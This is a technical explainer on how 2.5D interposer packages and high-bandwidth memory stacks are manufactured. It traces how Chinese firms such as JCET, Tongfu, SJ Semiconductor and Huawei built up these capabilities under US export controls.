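# China's domestic 2.5D and high-bandwidth memory packaging under export controls

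## How 2.5D packages and memory stacks are made

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning. The leading ones ship as packages that hold one or more processor dies (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer) and several blocks of memory. In 2.5D packaging, a manufacturer mounts these pieces side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and then mounts the interposer on an ordinary package substrate. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies connected vertically through the silicon. Since 2020, Chinese companies including the packaging firms SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu, the electronics company Huawei and the memory maker CXMT have been building up both techniques. Over the same period, the United States and its allies have restricted China's access to advanced chips, HBM and some of the tools. The manufacturing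 steps are much the same across the industry.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a language model's accelerator reads the model's weights from memory, along with a growing store of results from the conversation so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes most of this work as limited by memory bandwidth, meaning the processor spends more time waiting for data than computing. Computing power grows about threefold every two years while HBM bandwidth only doubles, according to Fireside Alpha's account of a talk by a Micron engineer.

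HBM gets its high bandwidth from a wide data bus. An HBM3 stack has a 1,024-bit bus, while DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM (the working memory of computers), has a 64-bit one. Both can run each data line at 6.4 gigabits per second, so DDR5 moves 64 × 6.4 / 8 = 51 gigabytes per second and an HBM3 stack moves 819. *HBM Package Interconnection Pseudo All-Channel Signal Integrity Simulation* also gives this sixteenfold advantage. Eight such stacks around a processor supply about 6.6 terabytes per second in a worked example from Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

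All of those lines have to cross from the memory to the processor, and neither a circuit board nor a package substrate has room for them. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) lists lines 10 micrometres (µm) wide with 10 µm gaps for conventional packages that put several chips on one substrate, which allows 50 wires per millimetre in each layer. The bottom die of an HBM3 stack described in *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (Lee, Park and colleagues) measures 10.8 by 9.8 mm, so one substrate layer could pass about 540 wires along its longer edge. That is about half the data lines, with no room left for power, control or shielding. Organic interposer wiring, with 2 µm lines and gaps, fits 250 wires per millimetre, and the finest silicon wiring in Yu's slides, at 0.4 µm, fits 1,250.

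*HexaMesh* (2022) gives a spacing of 30 to 60 µm for the microbumps between chip and interposer, and 150 to 200 µm for the larger C4 bumps between interposer and substrate. A square millimetre holds 625 solder joints at a spacing of 40 µm, compared with 44 at 150 µm.

Short wires also reduce delay and energy use, so designers place the memory stacks right next to the processor. Usually only two of the processor's four edges are free for memory, because the other two carry links off the package. This limits the number of stacks, so designers have to make them taller to add capacity.

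### A package on a silicon interposer

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), has produced 2.5D packages since 2012 under the name CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The original version uses a silicon interposer, which contains wires but no transistors. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the manufacturing sequence.

A coating tool spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive film, on a blank wafer, and a lithography tool prints the pattern of holes in the film. A deep reactive-ion etcher then cuts narrow, straight-walled holes partway through the silicon. *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs* reports holes 110 µm deep and 12 µm across on a 12-inch wafer. Deposition tools line the holes with an insulator and a barrier metal that keeps copper out of the silicon. A sputtering tool adds a thin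 copper seed layer, an electroplating tool fills the rest with copper, and a chemical-mechanical polisher removes the excess. The result is a through-silicon via, or TSV. Filling is the slowest and most expensive of the via steps, according to *Through-Silicon via Device Non-Destructive Defect Evaluation Using Ultra-High-Resolution Acoustic Microscopy System*.

The factory then adds the wiring one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down silicon dioxide, lithography and etching tools cut trenches in it, sputtering and plating fill the trenches with copper, and the polisher levels the surface. Chip fabs make the upper wiring of a processor in much the same way, so foundries tend to do 2.5D packaging in-house. Independent packaging companies generally have to buy the silicon interposer from a foundry, according to SemiAnalysis.

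Larger interposers are harder to make. A lithography tool exposes about 858 square millimetres at a time, an area called a reticle, and an interposer for a large accelerator covers several. The tool has to print it in sections with different masks and join the patterns at the seams, a process called stitching. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, counts a reticle as 830 square millimetres and reports interposers of three reticles made with four masks. They expected serious difficulty at four reticles. Extra exposures slow production, the seams become harder to align, few interposers of that size fit on a wafer, and each one is more likely to contain a defect. TSMC's *CoWoS* page now lists silicon interposers up to 3.3 reticles and recommends other types above that.

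Manufacturers repeat sputtering, lithography and plating to form the microbumps, which are small copper pillars with solder caps. A wet or dry etcher then removes the leftover metal between them.

A flip-chip bonder, a precise pick-and-place machine, then sets the processor dies and finished HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, which already carries flux to clean the metal. A reflow oven melts the solder, and a washer removes the flux. A dispenser fills the gaps under the dies with a resin called underfill, and a molding press encases the tops. Manufacturers test the dies before bonding and attach only good ones, since one defective memory stack can waste everything else on the interposer.

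Once the dies are in place, workers flip the wafer, thin the back to about 100 µm with a grinder, and polish it to expose the copper. Engineers told Semiconductor Engineering for *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* that if the vias vary in depth, the grinder can hit some of them and contaminate the silicon and the grinding wheel with copper. The molded dies may keep the thin wafer stiff enough. If not, a temporary bonder glues it to a carrier wafer, and a debonder releases it later. SJ Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), lists copper reveal and temporary bonding among the company's core processes.

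Plating tools put C4 bumps on the exposed back, a dicing saw separates the modules, and another flip-chip bonder mounts each one on its substrate.

Before assembly, a wafer prober presses fine needles onto each die while automated test equipment checks voltage, current, timing and function. Finished packages go through a final test, and often a system-level test that runs them as a server would. Heat makes testing harder, and SJ Semiconductor is developing test platforms for packages that draw 500 and 1,200 watts.

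### Organic interposers and silicon bridges

An organic interposer replaces the silicon with redistribution layers (RDL), which are fine copper wires in polymer. A coater applies the polymer, a lithography tool patterns it, sputtering and plating form the copper, and an etcher removes the seed layer between the lines. The process needs no deep etcher because there is no silicon to drill through. SJ Semiconductor's glossary defines both RDL and bumping by sputtering, lithography, plating and etching. A packaging company with a bumping line therefore already owns most of the types of tools it needs, though that does not mean it can make 2 µm lines over a large area.

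Organic interposers have coarser wiring than silicon ones. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of packaging for vehicles, describes an organic interposer of more than 560 square millimetres that joined one HBM stack to two logic dies through over 9,000 chip joints. It ran the memory at up to 3.2 gigabits per second per pin, half the HBM3 rate. TSMC has made its own organic version in volume since 2023. The polymer flexes slightly, which relieves the strain between a processor and a substrate that expand at different rates. It also warps, and SJ Semiconductor lists warpage control among the problems it had to solve for large organic interposers.

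Silicon bridges provide fine wiring only where dies need it. In the process that Hu and colleagues describe, the factory first plates tall copper posts on a carrier wafer, places small, pretested silicon bridges between them, and fills the remaining space with molding compound. After polishing the surface flat, it adds a redistribution layer on top and attaches the processor and memory dies with microbumps. It then adds another redistribution layer and C4 bumps on the back and mounts the module on its substrate. The test package had three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges on an interposer of 43 by 58 mm. Some bridges had lines of 0.8 µm and others 2 µm.

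Using bridges improves yield because a defect spoils only one small bridge, which the factory can discard before assembly, and because the factory doesn't have to stitch masks across the whole interposer. The bridges in this design still need a deep etcher and a silicon line, since they contain TSVs and their finest wiring is made by the chip-fab method. SJ Semiconductor reports that ordinary dry grinding tends to crack the vias inside the bridges, so it uses a wet polish instead. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) describes another arrangement, which sets the bridge in a cavity in the package substrate and needs no separate interposer.

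### Building an HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies on top of a base die, a logic chip that manages data transfer between the memory and the processor. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, sets the interface for each generation so that stacks from different makers can work with the same processor.

The HBM2 figures in the table below follow JEDEC's text as TechPowerUp reproduced it. HBM3 uses the 6.4-gigabit rate described earlier. The HBM3E figures are from the general specification in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The HBM4 figures are from JEDEC's announcement in StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025), except the stack heights, which are from Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. Bandwidth is width times rate per pin, divided by eight.

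| Generation | Interface width | Data rate per pin | Bandwidth per stack | DRAM dies per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 bits | 2 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 2, 4 or 8 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 bits | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | up to 16 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 bits | up to 9.6 Gb/s | about 1.2 TB/s | 8 or 12 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 bits | up to 8 Gb/s | 2 TB/s | 4, 8, 12 or 16 |

HBM2E, the generation between HBM2 and HBM3, kept the 1,024-bit interface and ran the pins faster. Products can also run faster than the standard specifies. For example, Siemens (2026) lists HBM4 rates up to 12.8 gigabits per second per pin.

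A DRAM wafer for HBM needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), which the maker usually forms partway through the wafer's fabrication, after the transistors. This takes the same kinds of deep etchers, deposition tools and platers as an interposer line. Patel and colleagues call these tools the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, and say that the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity. The vias also take up space. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, gets 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre from a DDR4 die and 0.16 from an HBM3 die. Some of the vias carry power, which has to reach the top of the stack without losing too much voltage. SK hynix spread nearly six times as many of these power vias around its HBM3E die and cut one of the voltage drops by up to 75%.

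Bumping tools then add microbumps to the front of the wafer. A temporary bonder fixes the wafer to a silicon or glass carrier, a grinder thins the wafer from the back, an etcher exposes the tips of the vias, and plating adds bumps to the back. The top die in the stack needs neither vias nor a second set of bumps. The other dies end up 30 to 50 µm thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, and dies this thin bend and break easily.

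Once a DRAM wafer has been released from its carrier, tested and diced, a bonder stacks the good dies on a wafer of base dies. The stacks are molded, tested while still on the wafer, and then sawn apart. An unrecoverable fault in one die can ruin the whole stack, so losses compound with every added layer.

### Thermocompression, mass reflow and hybrid bonding

Memory makers differ most in how they join the dies. In thermocompression bonding (TCB) with film, a laminator puts a sheet of non-conductive film on the die, and a thermocompression bonder presses the die down with heat. The film softens and flows around the bumps as the solder joins, and the pressure breaks up oxide on the metal. The process is slow because the bonder repeats the whole cycle for every layer. Lee and colleagues at SK hynix note that the number of bumps is also limited, because more bumps need more force to push the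 film aside, and too much force cracks the die. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026) lists voids and trapped filler particles around the bumps as the usual defects.

Mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF) joins stacked dies in a batch. A bonder dips each die in flux and places it, a reflow oven melts all the joints together, and a molding press forces liquid compound between and around the dies. SK hynix, which developed the method, reports a threefold gain in productivity. MR-MUF stacks also dissipate heat better. TrendForce (2025) puts the thermal conductivity of the molded material at about twice that of film, and the process avoids heavy pressure, which leaves room for extra "dummy" bumps that carry heat but no signals. Lee and colleagues found that an eight-die MR-MUF stack ran 14 °C cooler than a film version. This was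 the maker's own test at 2 gigabits per second per pin, well below HBM3 speed, so the difference in a working accelerator could be larger or smaller.

Most problems in MR-MUF come from warpage and trapped air. A warped die holds some bumps above their pads, so the solder never wets them. Lee and colleagues found that joints were sound when dies warped by no more than 20 µm in either direction, and they raised this limit to 30 µm by changing the order of placement. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to warp in the same direction, so mixing them up let the warpage partly cancel. Air pockets collected under the middle of the dies until the team lined up the streams of molding compound with the centre of each die, which reduced the void rate to zero in their tests. TrendForce reports that the narrower gaps in taller stacks make filling harder.

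The two methods have since become harder to tell apart. For its 12-die HBM3, whose dies are 40% thinner than before, SK hynix added a short burst of high heat as each die is placed. The heat tacks the bumps in place and holds the die flat until the oven finishes the bond. This probably explains why Patel and colleagues write that SK hynix avoided thermocompression, then a few paragraphs later describe its dependence on thermocompression bonders. A factory that has these bonders could therefore be using either method.

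Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. A polisher flattens the copper pads and the insulator around them, a plasma tool prepares the surfaces, a cleaner removes particles, and a high-accuracy bonder brings the two sides together. The insulators stick on contact, and an annealing furnace at 200 to 300 °C then makes the copper expand until the pads meet. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the insulator may vary by only about 0.2 nanometres and that one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold many pads apart. The typical defects are voids caused by particles and pads that polishing has left too low or too high. Heat moves more freely with no solder or resin between the dies, and Samsung claims more than 20% lower thermal resistance than with thermocompression.

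Throughput depends on whether the bonder joins whole wafers or single dies. Wafer-to-wafer bonding aligns two wafers once and joins all their dies in a single operation, but it requires dies of the same size and joins bad dies along with good ones. Die-to-wafer bonding lets the maker select tested dies, but the bonder has to place them one at a time. Tom's Hardware cites 1,600 to 2,000 placements per hour for current machines, so one bonder could build at most about 130 to 170 stacks of 12 dies in an hour. Both methods make testing harder, because probe needles scratch the pads, which have to stay almost perfectly flat, and shed particles onto them.

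Those costs have kept hybrid bonding out of HBM so far. Its main advantage for memory is that removing the bumps makes room for more dies in a stack. JEDEC made this much less urgent by raising the stack height limit from 720 to 775 µm, the thickness of a standard wafer, which lets sixteen dies fit with microbumps. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that SK hynix would stay with MR-MUF for its 16-die HBM4, and Semiconductor Engineering expects mass adoption of hybrid bonding only with HBM5, around the end of the decade. Hamed Gholami Derami of the materials company Brewer Science told the magazine about an intermediate approach, in which makers would hybrid-bond DRAM dies in face-to-face pairs and then stack the pairs with microbumps. They could then keep using their thermocompression and reflow tools.

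## What China could package before 2021

In the early 2010s, Chinese packaging companies mostly used older assembly methods, in which thin wires connect the edges of a chip to its package. JCET and Tongfu then bought foreign factories with better methods, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, started a company with JCET to put bumps on 12-inch wafers. By 2020, Huawei was selling a 2.5D package with HBM, but the chips inside came from Taiwan and South Korea.

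### What JCET and Tongfu bought

JCET, based in Jiangyin in Jiangsu province, bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore in 2015 for about $780 million. STATS ChipPAC was the larger company, and JCET needed help from SMIC and the China IC Fund, the state's main investment fund for chipmaking, to pay for the purchase. JCET gained factories in Singapore and South Korea and large foreign customers, including the American chip designer Qualcomm. It also gained fan-out packaging, in which a factory embeds a die in molding compound and runs redistribution layers over the surface, past the edges of the die. An organic interposer uses much the same molding and copper wiring, with finer lines.

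In 2016 Tongfu, from Nantong in the same province, bought 85% of two assembly and test plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, from the American processor company AMD for about $371 million. The plants came with staff who knew how to mount big processors on substrates and test them. AMD kept the remaining 15% and went on sending its processors there, so Tongfu also gained a large, steady customer. The plants did not bring 2.5D experience. AMD had been selling a graphics processor with HBM on a silicon interposer since 2015, but the Taiwanese company UMC made the interposer and another, ASE, assembled the package.

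### A company for bumping wafers

A foundry delivers finished wafers, and a packaging company cuts them up and mounts the chips. Bumping comes between these steps and resembles chipmaking more than traditional packaging. SMIC and JCET set up a joint company for bumping in 2014. Its original Chinese name was 中芯长电, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a broker's summary of the company's prospectus. That name combines the names of the two founders. The Chinese name changed after SMIC left, but the company was already called SJ Semiconductor in English.

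SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction Disposal of Subsidiary* (2021), a stock exchange notice, puts SMIC's stake in the company at 55.87%, the China IC Fund's at 29.31%, JCET's at 8.62% and Qualcomm's at 5.86%, with employees holding the rest. The parent company is in the Cayman Islands and the factory is in Jiangyin, JCET's home city. *SMIC plans to sell its entire equity interest in subsidiary* (Zhang, 2021) gives a registered capital of $330 million and a planned investment of $1.2 billion.

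SJ Semiconductor describes itself as one of the first companies in mainland China to bump 12-inch wafers in volume, and the first to offer the service for 14-nanometre chips, the most advanced that SMIC then made. It used a chip fab's management systems on its lines from the beginning, which it considers an advantage over companies that started in traditional packaging. In 2020 it had revenue of $216.8 million and a profit of about $8 million, according to SMIC.

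In 2019 SJ Semiconductor announced SmartPoser, a brand for multi-chip packages, including 2.5D ones. But Chen and Li report that the company was still building and validating its multi-chip lines in 2022, when those lines brought in only 5.3% of its revenue. Before 2021 it was essentially a bumping company, though it had much of the equipment and experience that an interposer line needs.

### How Huawei's first Ascend 910 was built

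Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, already had access to leading-edge packaging through TSMC. TSMC (2014) announced that HiSilicon had used CoWoS, TSMC's 2.5D process, to join 16-nanometre logic dies to a 28-nanometre input/output die in a networking processor. SMIC and JCET founded their bumping company the same year.

In 2019 Huawei presented the Ascend 910, its first accelerator for training AI models in data centres, at the chip-design conference Hot Chips. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) showed a package with eight dies.

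| Die | Number | Area of each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvian | 1 | 456 mm² | 32 AI cores, processor cores and on-chip memory |
| Nimbus | 1 | 168 mm² | input and output |
| HBM2 stack | 4 | 96 mm² | 32 GB of memory in total |
| Dummy die | 2 | 110 mm² | keeps the package mechanically even |

TSMC made the Vitruvian die on N7+, a 7-nanometre process that used extreme-ultraviolet lithography for some layers. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, thought Nimbus probably came from an older 12- or 16-nanometre process, which would have made it cheaper. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says Nimbus was made on a 16-nanometre process.

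The dummy dies contain no working circuits. ServeTheHome's *Huawei Ascend 910 Provides a NVIDIA AI Training Alternative* does not count them toward the chip's size, but they still take up room on the interposer.

The four memory stacks supplied 1,228 gigabytes per second, or 307 each. Over a 1,024-bit interface, that is 2.4 gigabits per second per pin. The original HBM2 standard specified 2 gigabits, and CSET matches the higher speed to a later revision. Huawei did not name the memory maker, but only Samsung and SK hynix sold HBM2 in 2019, so the stacks must have come from one of them.

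Huawei did not name the type of interposer either, but the evidence strongly suggests silicon and CoWoS. The eight dies cover 1,228 mm², or about 1.4 reticles, excluding the gaps between them, so a silicon interposer would have needed stitching. TSMC could do that in 2019. The timeline on its website lists another customer's AI training chip from that year with four HBM2 stacks, 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a 1.5-reticle interposer. TSMC did not put its organic interposer into volume production until 2023.

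Huawei also used CoWoS for its Kunpeng 920 server processor. The processor placed 7-nanometre compute dies and a 16-nanometre input/output die on an interposer made with a 65-nanometre process, according to Chips and Cheese's *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture*. The Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes named HiSilicon, Nvidia and Xilinx as TSMC's three major CoWoS customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Could Possibly Tap Into TSMC's CoWoS Packaging For Next-Generation GPUs*.

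The Kunpeng comparison is not conclusive, however. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* finds that two versions of that processor contain the same silicon dies but come from different countries and use different packaging technologies. Huawei could evidently move a design from one type of package to another. The Ascend would have been harder to move because its HBM needed the fine wiring of an interposer.

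TechInsights put the finished chip's peak performance within 20% of Nvidia's A100, and a 512-chip cluster reached about 90% of the A100's score on a standard image-recognition training benchmark. Huawei began shipping servers with the chip in the first quarter of 2020.

### Huawei and SMIC lose their suppliers

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send it items covered by US export rules. Most chips made in Taiwan fell outside those rules, and TSMC kept working for Huawei, which accounted for 13% to 15% of its sales by late 2019, according to Chen's *Alibaba ramping up TSMC orders as Huawei moves to mainland for chips*. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology. In August it extended them again to chips that other companies had designed,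 including memory.

After 15 September 2020, TSMC needed a licence for any shipment to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TSMC stopped producing the Ascend 910. Huawei lost its source of 7-nanometre dies and very probably of interposers and assembly, while Samsung and SK hynix now needed licences to sell it HBM. TechInsights reports that Huawei could no longer supply systems with the chip, although customers could still rent time on those in its cloud.

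Huawei had begun moving chip orders to the mainland by May 2020, but SMIC's best process was 14 nanometres. CSET finds no sign of the Ascend 910B, a domestically made successor to the Ascend 910, before it appeared in technical documents in October 2022.

On 18 December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the Entity List, along with related companies including SJ Semiconductor, SMIC's bumping company. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell them American tools, parts and materials. JCET and Tongfu, the two companies with the most foreign customers, stayed off the list and could still buy equipment under the ordinary rules.

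Four months later, on 22 April 2021, SMIC agreed to sell its entire 55.87% stake in SJ Semiconductor for about $397 million. The price almost exactly matched an independent valuation of the whole company at about $710 million at the end of 2020. Two investment vehicles of China Merchants Bank paid $200 million, three funds managed by the investment bank CICC paid $100 million, and two investment funds from Suzhou paid the rest. The China IC Fund, already SJ Semiconductor's second-largest shareholder, was also an investor in the fund behind one of the Suzhou buyers.

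SMIC told its shareholders only that the price was fair and that it would gain about $231 million. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips*, a reprinted South China Morning Post story, reports a widespread view that the sale was meant to lower the risk of US restrictions on SJ Semiconductor. The dates don't fit that explanation well, since SJ Semiconductor was already on the list in its own right. Separation from SMIC may still have made it easier to raise money and reassure suppliers and customers. The two companies continued to work closely together, according to the same story.

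### Packaging as a way around older processes

Huawei was planning more ambitious packages before it lost access to TSMC. Liao and colleagues showed a future training chip with two processor dies stacked on memory dies, all on an interposer with 12 stacks of HBM2E. They also sketched phone processors with DRAM stacked directly on the logic. They argued that many chips had already reached the largest size a lithography tool could print, even at 7 nanometres, and that processors could work through data far faster than memory could deliver it. These plans combined stacking with the most advanced logic available, but after September 2020 Huawei had to consider stacking as a partial replacement for that logic.

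In September 2021, China Electronics News (2021) also asked whether research into advanced packaging would replace research into advanced chipmaking. Interest centred on chiplets, small dies that designers combine in one package instead of making a single large chip. The newspaper cited a forecast by research firm Omdia that the chiplet market would grow from $5.8 billion in 2024 to more than $57 billion in 2035. Che reported in *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post story, that Chinese experts disagreed about whether chiplets offered a shortcut to self-sufficiency. One thought chiplets could improve the performance of Chinese-made chips but could not replace advanced manufacturing.

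Huawei's figures allow a rough estimate of how far packaging could help. An AI core on the Ascend 910 measures 1.9 by 3 mm, or 5.7 mm², on the N7+ process. Liao and colleagues give 13.2 mm² for a core and its memory, adjusted to 12 nm. If the two figures cover the same circuits, the 12 nm process needs about 2.3 times the area. Enlarging the whole Vitruvian die by that factor gives about 1,060 mm², too big for one exposure. Two 530 mm² dies would each fit in one exposure, and an interposer could join them. They would also yield better than a single large die, because each defect would ruin less silicon.

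Power consumption is a harder problem, because extra dies don't make the transistors any more efficient. TSMC said in 2014 that its 16-nanometre process could match the speed of its 28-nanometre one while using over 60% less power. A chip moved back to the older process would therefore need at least 2.5 times as much power for the same work, plus some more to move data between the dies. The penalty varies between pairs of processes, but a data centre has to supply the extra power for as long as the chip runs.

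HBM was the best reason for packaging, because a stack delivers the same bandwidth whichever process made the processor beside it. Liao and colleagues estimated that the Ascend 910's arithmetic units could take in about 2,000 times as much data per second as its HBM supplied, so for many tasks more memory bandwidth would help more than faster transistors. But no Chinese company was making HBM in 2020.

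## JCET and Tongfu, from 2021

JCET and Tongfu stayed off the Entity List and kept their foreign customers. JCET used its fan-out experience to develop XDFOI, a family of packages that includes an organic interposer. Tongfu grew mainly by packaging processors for AMD, and there is much less public evidence of its 2.5D work.

### What XDFOI is

In July 2021, JCET announced XDFOI, which it described as a fan-out package with no through-silicon vias (TSVs), several redistribution layers, and copper lines and gaps as narrow as 2 µm (JCET, 2021). JCET intended it for processors, graphics chips, AI chips and 5G equipment, including designs with HBM. The company claimed lower cost and higher reliability than a 2.5D package with TSVs, but gave no prices or test results. It expected volume production in the second half of 2022.

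JCET's XDFOI, short for "X-dimensional fan-out integration", covers several different packages. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the range in *Warpage and Reliability Study of Large Size XDFOI FO-MCM fcBGA*, a conference presentation from JCET. In the chip-first version, the factory molds the dies into an artificial wafer and builds the wiring over them. In the wiring-first version, it builds the wiring and then mounts the dies on top, so the wiring serves as an organic interposer. The range also includes a silicon interposer with TSVs and a 3D version that stacks chips.

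JCET's chart has no silicon bridge, whereas SJ Semiconductor offers both organic and bridge versions. A user called tokenanalyst reposted what appears to be a 2026 JCET statement in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum. The statement likewise lists silicon and organic interposers but no bridges.

To make the wiring-first version, workers build up layers of polymer and copper on a temporary carrier, then mount and mold the dies much as they would on a silicon interposer. They release the carrier, grind the top to expose the backs of the dies, and add solder bumps to the underside. An optional metal coating on the exposed silicon improves cooling and electrical shielding, according to JCET (2023). The finished interposer can be as thin as 50 µm. It also carries some of the wiring that would otherwise be in the package substrate, so the customer can use a simpler substrate.

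The order of the steps affects yield and wiring density. A wiring defect in a chip-first package wastes the processor embedded in it, while a wiring-first factory can inspect the interposer before mounting the processor. Bhattacharya and Rao, in *Multi-Chiplet Heterogeneous Integration Packaging for Semiconductor System Scaling*, give a wire pitch (one line plus one gap) above 10 µm for chip-first packages and above 4 µm for wiring-first ones. A package with HBM would normally need to be wiring-first.

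Yang and colleagues gave these limits for XDFOI in March 2023:

| | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution layers | up to 5 | up to 6 |
| Narrowest line / gap | 2 / 2 µm | 1.5 / 2.5 µm |
| Smallest via between layers | 10 µm | 8 µm |
| Smallest pad for a via | 20 µm | 17 µm |
| Microbump spacing | 40 µm | 40 µm |
| Largest size | 44 × 44 mm | 65 × 65 mm, planned for 2024 |

The advanced version has narrower lines but wider gaps, so its wire pitch is still 4 µm and each layer holds the same number of wires. It gains capacity from the sixth layer and the smaller pads. The wider gaps should also reduce interference between neighbouring wires.

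A 44 mm square covers 1,936 mm², or about 2.3 reticles, which would have been enough for the eight dies of the original Ascend 910. A 65 mm square covers about 4.9 reticles, more than the largest silicon interposer on TSMC's website. JCET did not say in its results announcements for 2025 and the first half of 2026 whether it had reached 65 mm.

### Organic wiring compared with silicon

JCET could add organic interposers with little new equipment because its bumping and fan-out lines already had the main types of tools. It did not need a deep etcher or a foundry's spare capacity.

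Semiconductor Engineering's *High Density Fan Out Packaging With Fine Pitch Embedded Trace RDL* shows three ways to make the wiring. Semi-additive plating grows copper lines in the openings of a photoresist pattern, while dual damascene is a version of the trench-and-polish method that chip fabs use. The newer embedded-trace method sinks the lines into the polymer. The choice affects whether a factory needs a polisher, so even a detailed list of JCET's tools might not show which kind of interposer it was making.

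In *高端先进封装*, a Chinese brokerage study, Chen and Chen (2025) link TSMC's development of organic and bridge versions to falling yields as silicon interposers grew larger. But organic interposers also have yield problems, and JCET has not published the yields needed for a comparison.

At the line widths given earlier, one wiring layer on silicon holds five times as many wires as an organic layer. To match one silicon layer, JCET's standard interposer would need all five of its layers to carry only signals.

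HBM does not need that much density, though. The longer edge of the bottom die in the HBM3 stack described earlier is 10.8 mm. The table below compares the number of wires that can cross that edge in one layer with the number of data lines in the memory interface.

| | Organic, 2 µm lines | Silicon, 0.4 µm lines |
|---|---|---|
| Wires per millimetre per layer | 250 | 1,250 |
| Wires across a 10.8 mm edge | 2,700 | 13,500 |
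| Share of a layer used by 1,024 data lines (HBM3, HBM3E) | 38% | 8% |
| Share of a layer used by 2,048 data lines (HBM4) | 76% | 15% |

If designers put a ground wire beside every data line to limit interference, the shares double. HBM3 would still fit in one organic layer, but HBM4 would need two. Real designs have less room, because the interface also has control and clock lines and its contacts may not spread along the whole edge.

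The microbumps also limit the wiring, because wires from the inner rows have to pass between the pads of the outer rows. Pads 20 µm wide and 40 µm apart from centre to centre leave 20 µm of clear space, enough for four lines at 2 µm. JCET's advanced version has room for five, and silicon lines of 0.4 µm would allow 24. This is why an organic interposer needs several layers even though one layer could in principle hold enough wires.

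Links between two processor dies benefit more from silicon than links to memory do, because engineers can split a processor more freely when thousands of wires cross each millimetre of the boundary between its halves. Organic interposers therefore suit designs that use packaging mainly to attach memory.

A wire 2 µm wide has a fifth of the resistance of a 0.4 µm wire of the same thickness, so it loses less of the signal. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020), a paper from the American packaging company Amkor, puts the limit for signals between dies on a silicon interposer at about 4 gigahertz, because the silicon degrades them. A signal that switches on every bit completes one cycle every two bits, so HBM3 at 6.4 gigabits per second reaches 3.2 gigahertz. The fastest HBM3E, at 9.6 gigabits per second, reaches 4.8 gigahertz, so by this measure a silicon interposer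 would have trouble carrying it. But Amkor sells organic interposers, and the practical limit depends on the length and shape of the wires.

Warpage is the main disadvantage of organic wiring. Yang and colleagues measured it on test packages of 6,000 mm², each with a 1,200 mm² fan-out module of one to four dies on a 20-layer substrate. With silicon of the standard thickness, the molded wafers bowed by about 1.6 mm whether each module had two, three or four dies. Changing the thickness of all three dies in one design doubled the bow to 3.1 mm. It reached 4.1 mm after the first polymer layer, and the team had to correct the wafer before continuing.

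All eight designs then passed 1,000 temperature cycles. This is evidence that JCET could make large fan-out packages that last, but the tests used the chip-first version with only two metal layers, not the wiring-first interposer with four to six layers that an HBM package would need. *Novel Low-Warpage Hyper RDL (HRDL) Interposer*, from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, notes that warpage and surface unevenness get worse with every added layer, while fine lithography leaves less room for misalignment.

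Warpage also makes final assembly harder. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes an organic interposer that warped so much with temperature that engineers turned to thermocompression bonding to attach it to its substrate. A packaging company that adopts organic interposers may therefore spend less on etchers but more on bonders.

### How much JCET ships

In January 2023, JCET announced that XDFOI had entered high-volume manufacturing on schedule. The company had packaged 4-nanometre chips for international customers, with a maximum area of about 1,500 mm². It did not name the customers or specify whether the area referred to the interposer or the whole package. No mainland foundry could make 4-nanometre chips at the time, so the dies must have come from abroad.

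The announcement shows that JCET was shipping some form of XDFOI to paying customers, but not necessarily 2.5D packages with HBM, because the name also covers chip-first packages without an interposer. JCET's product page, *High Performance Computing*, is similarly ambiguous. It describes XDFOI as in "stable mass production" across 2D, 2.5D and 3D types and names no product.

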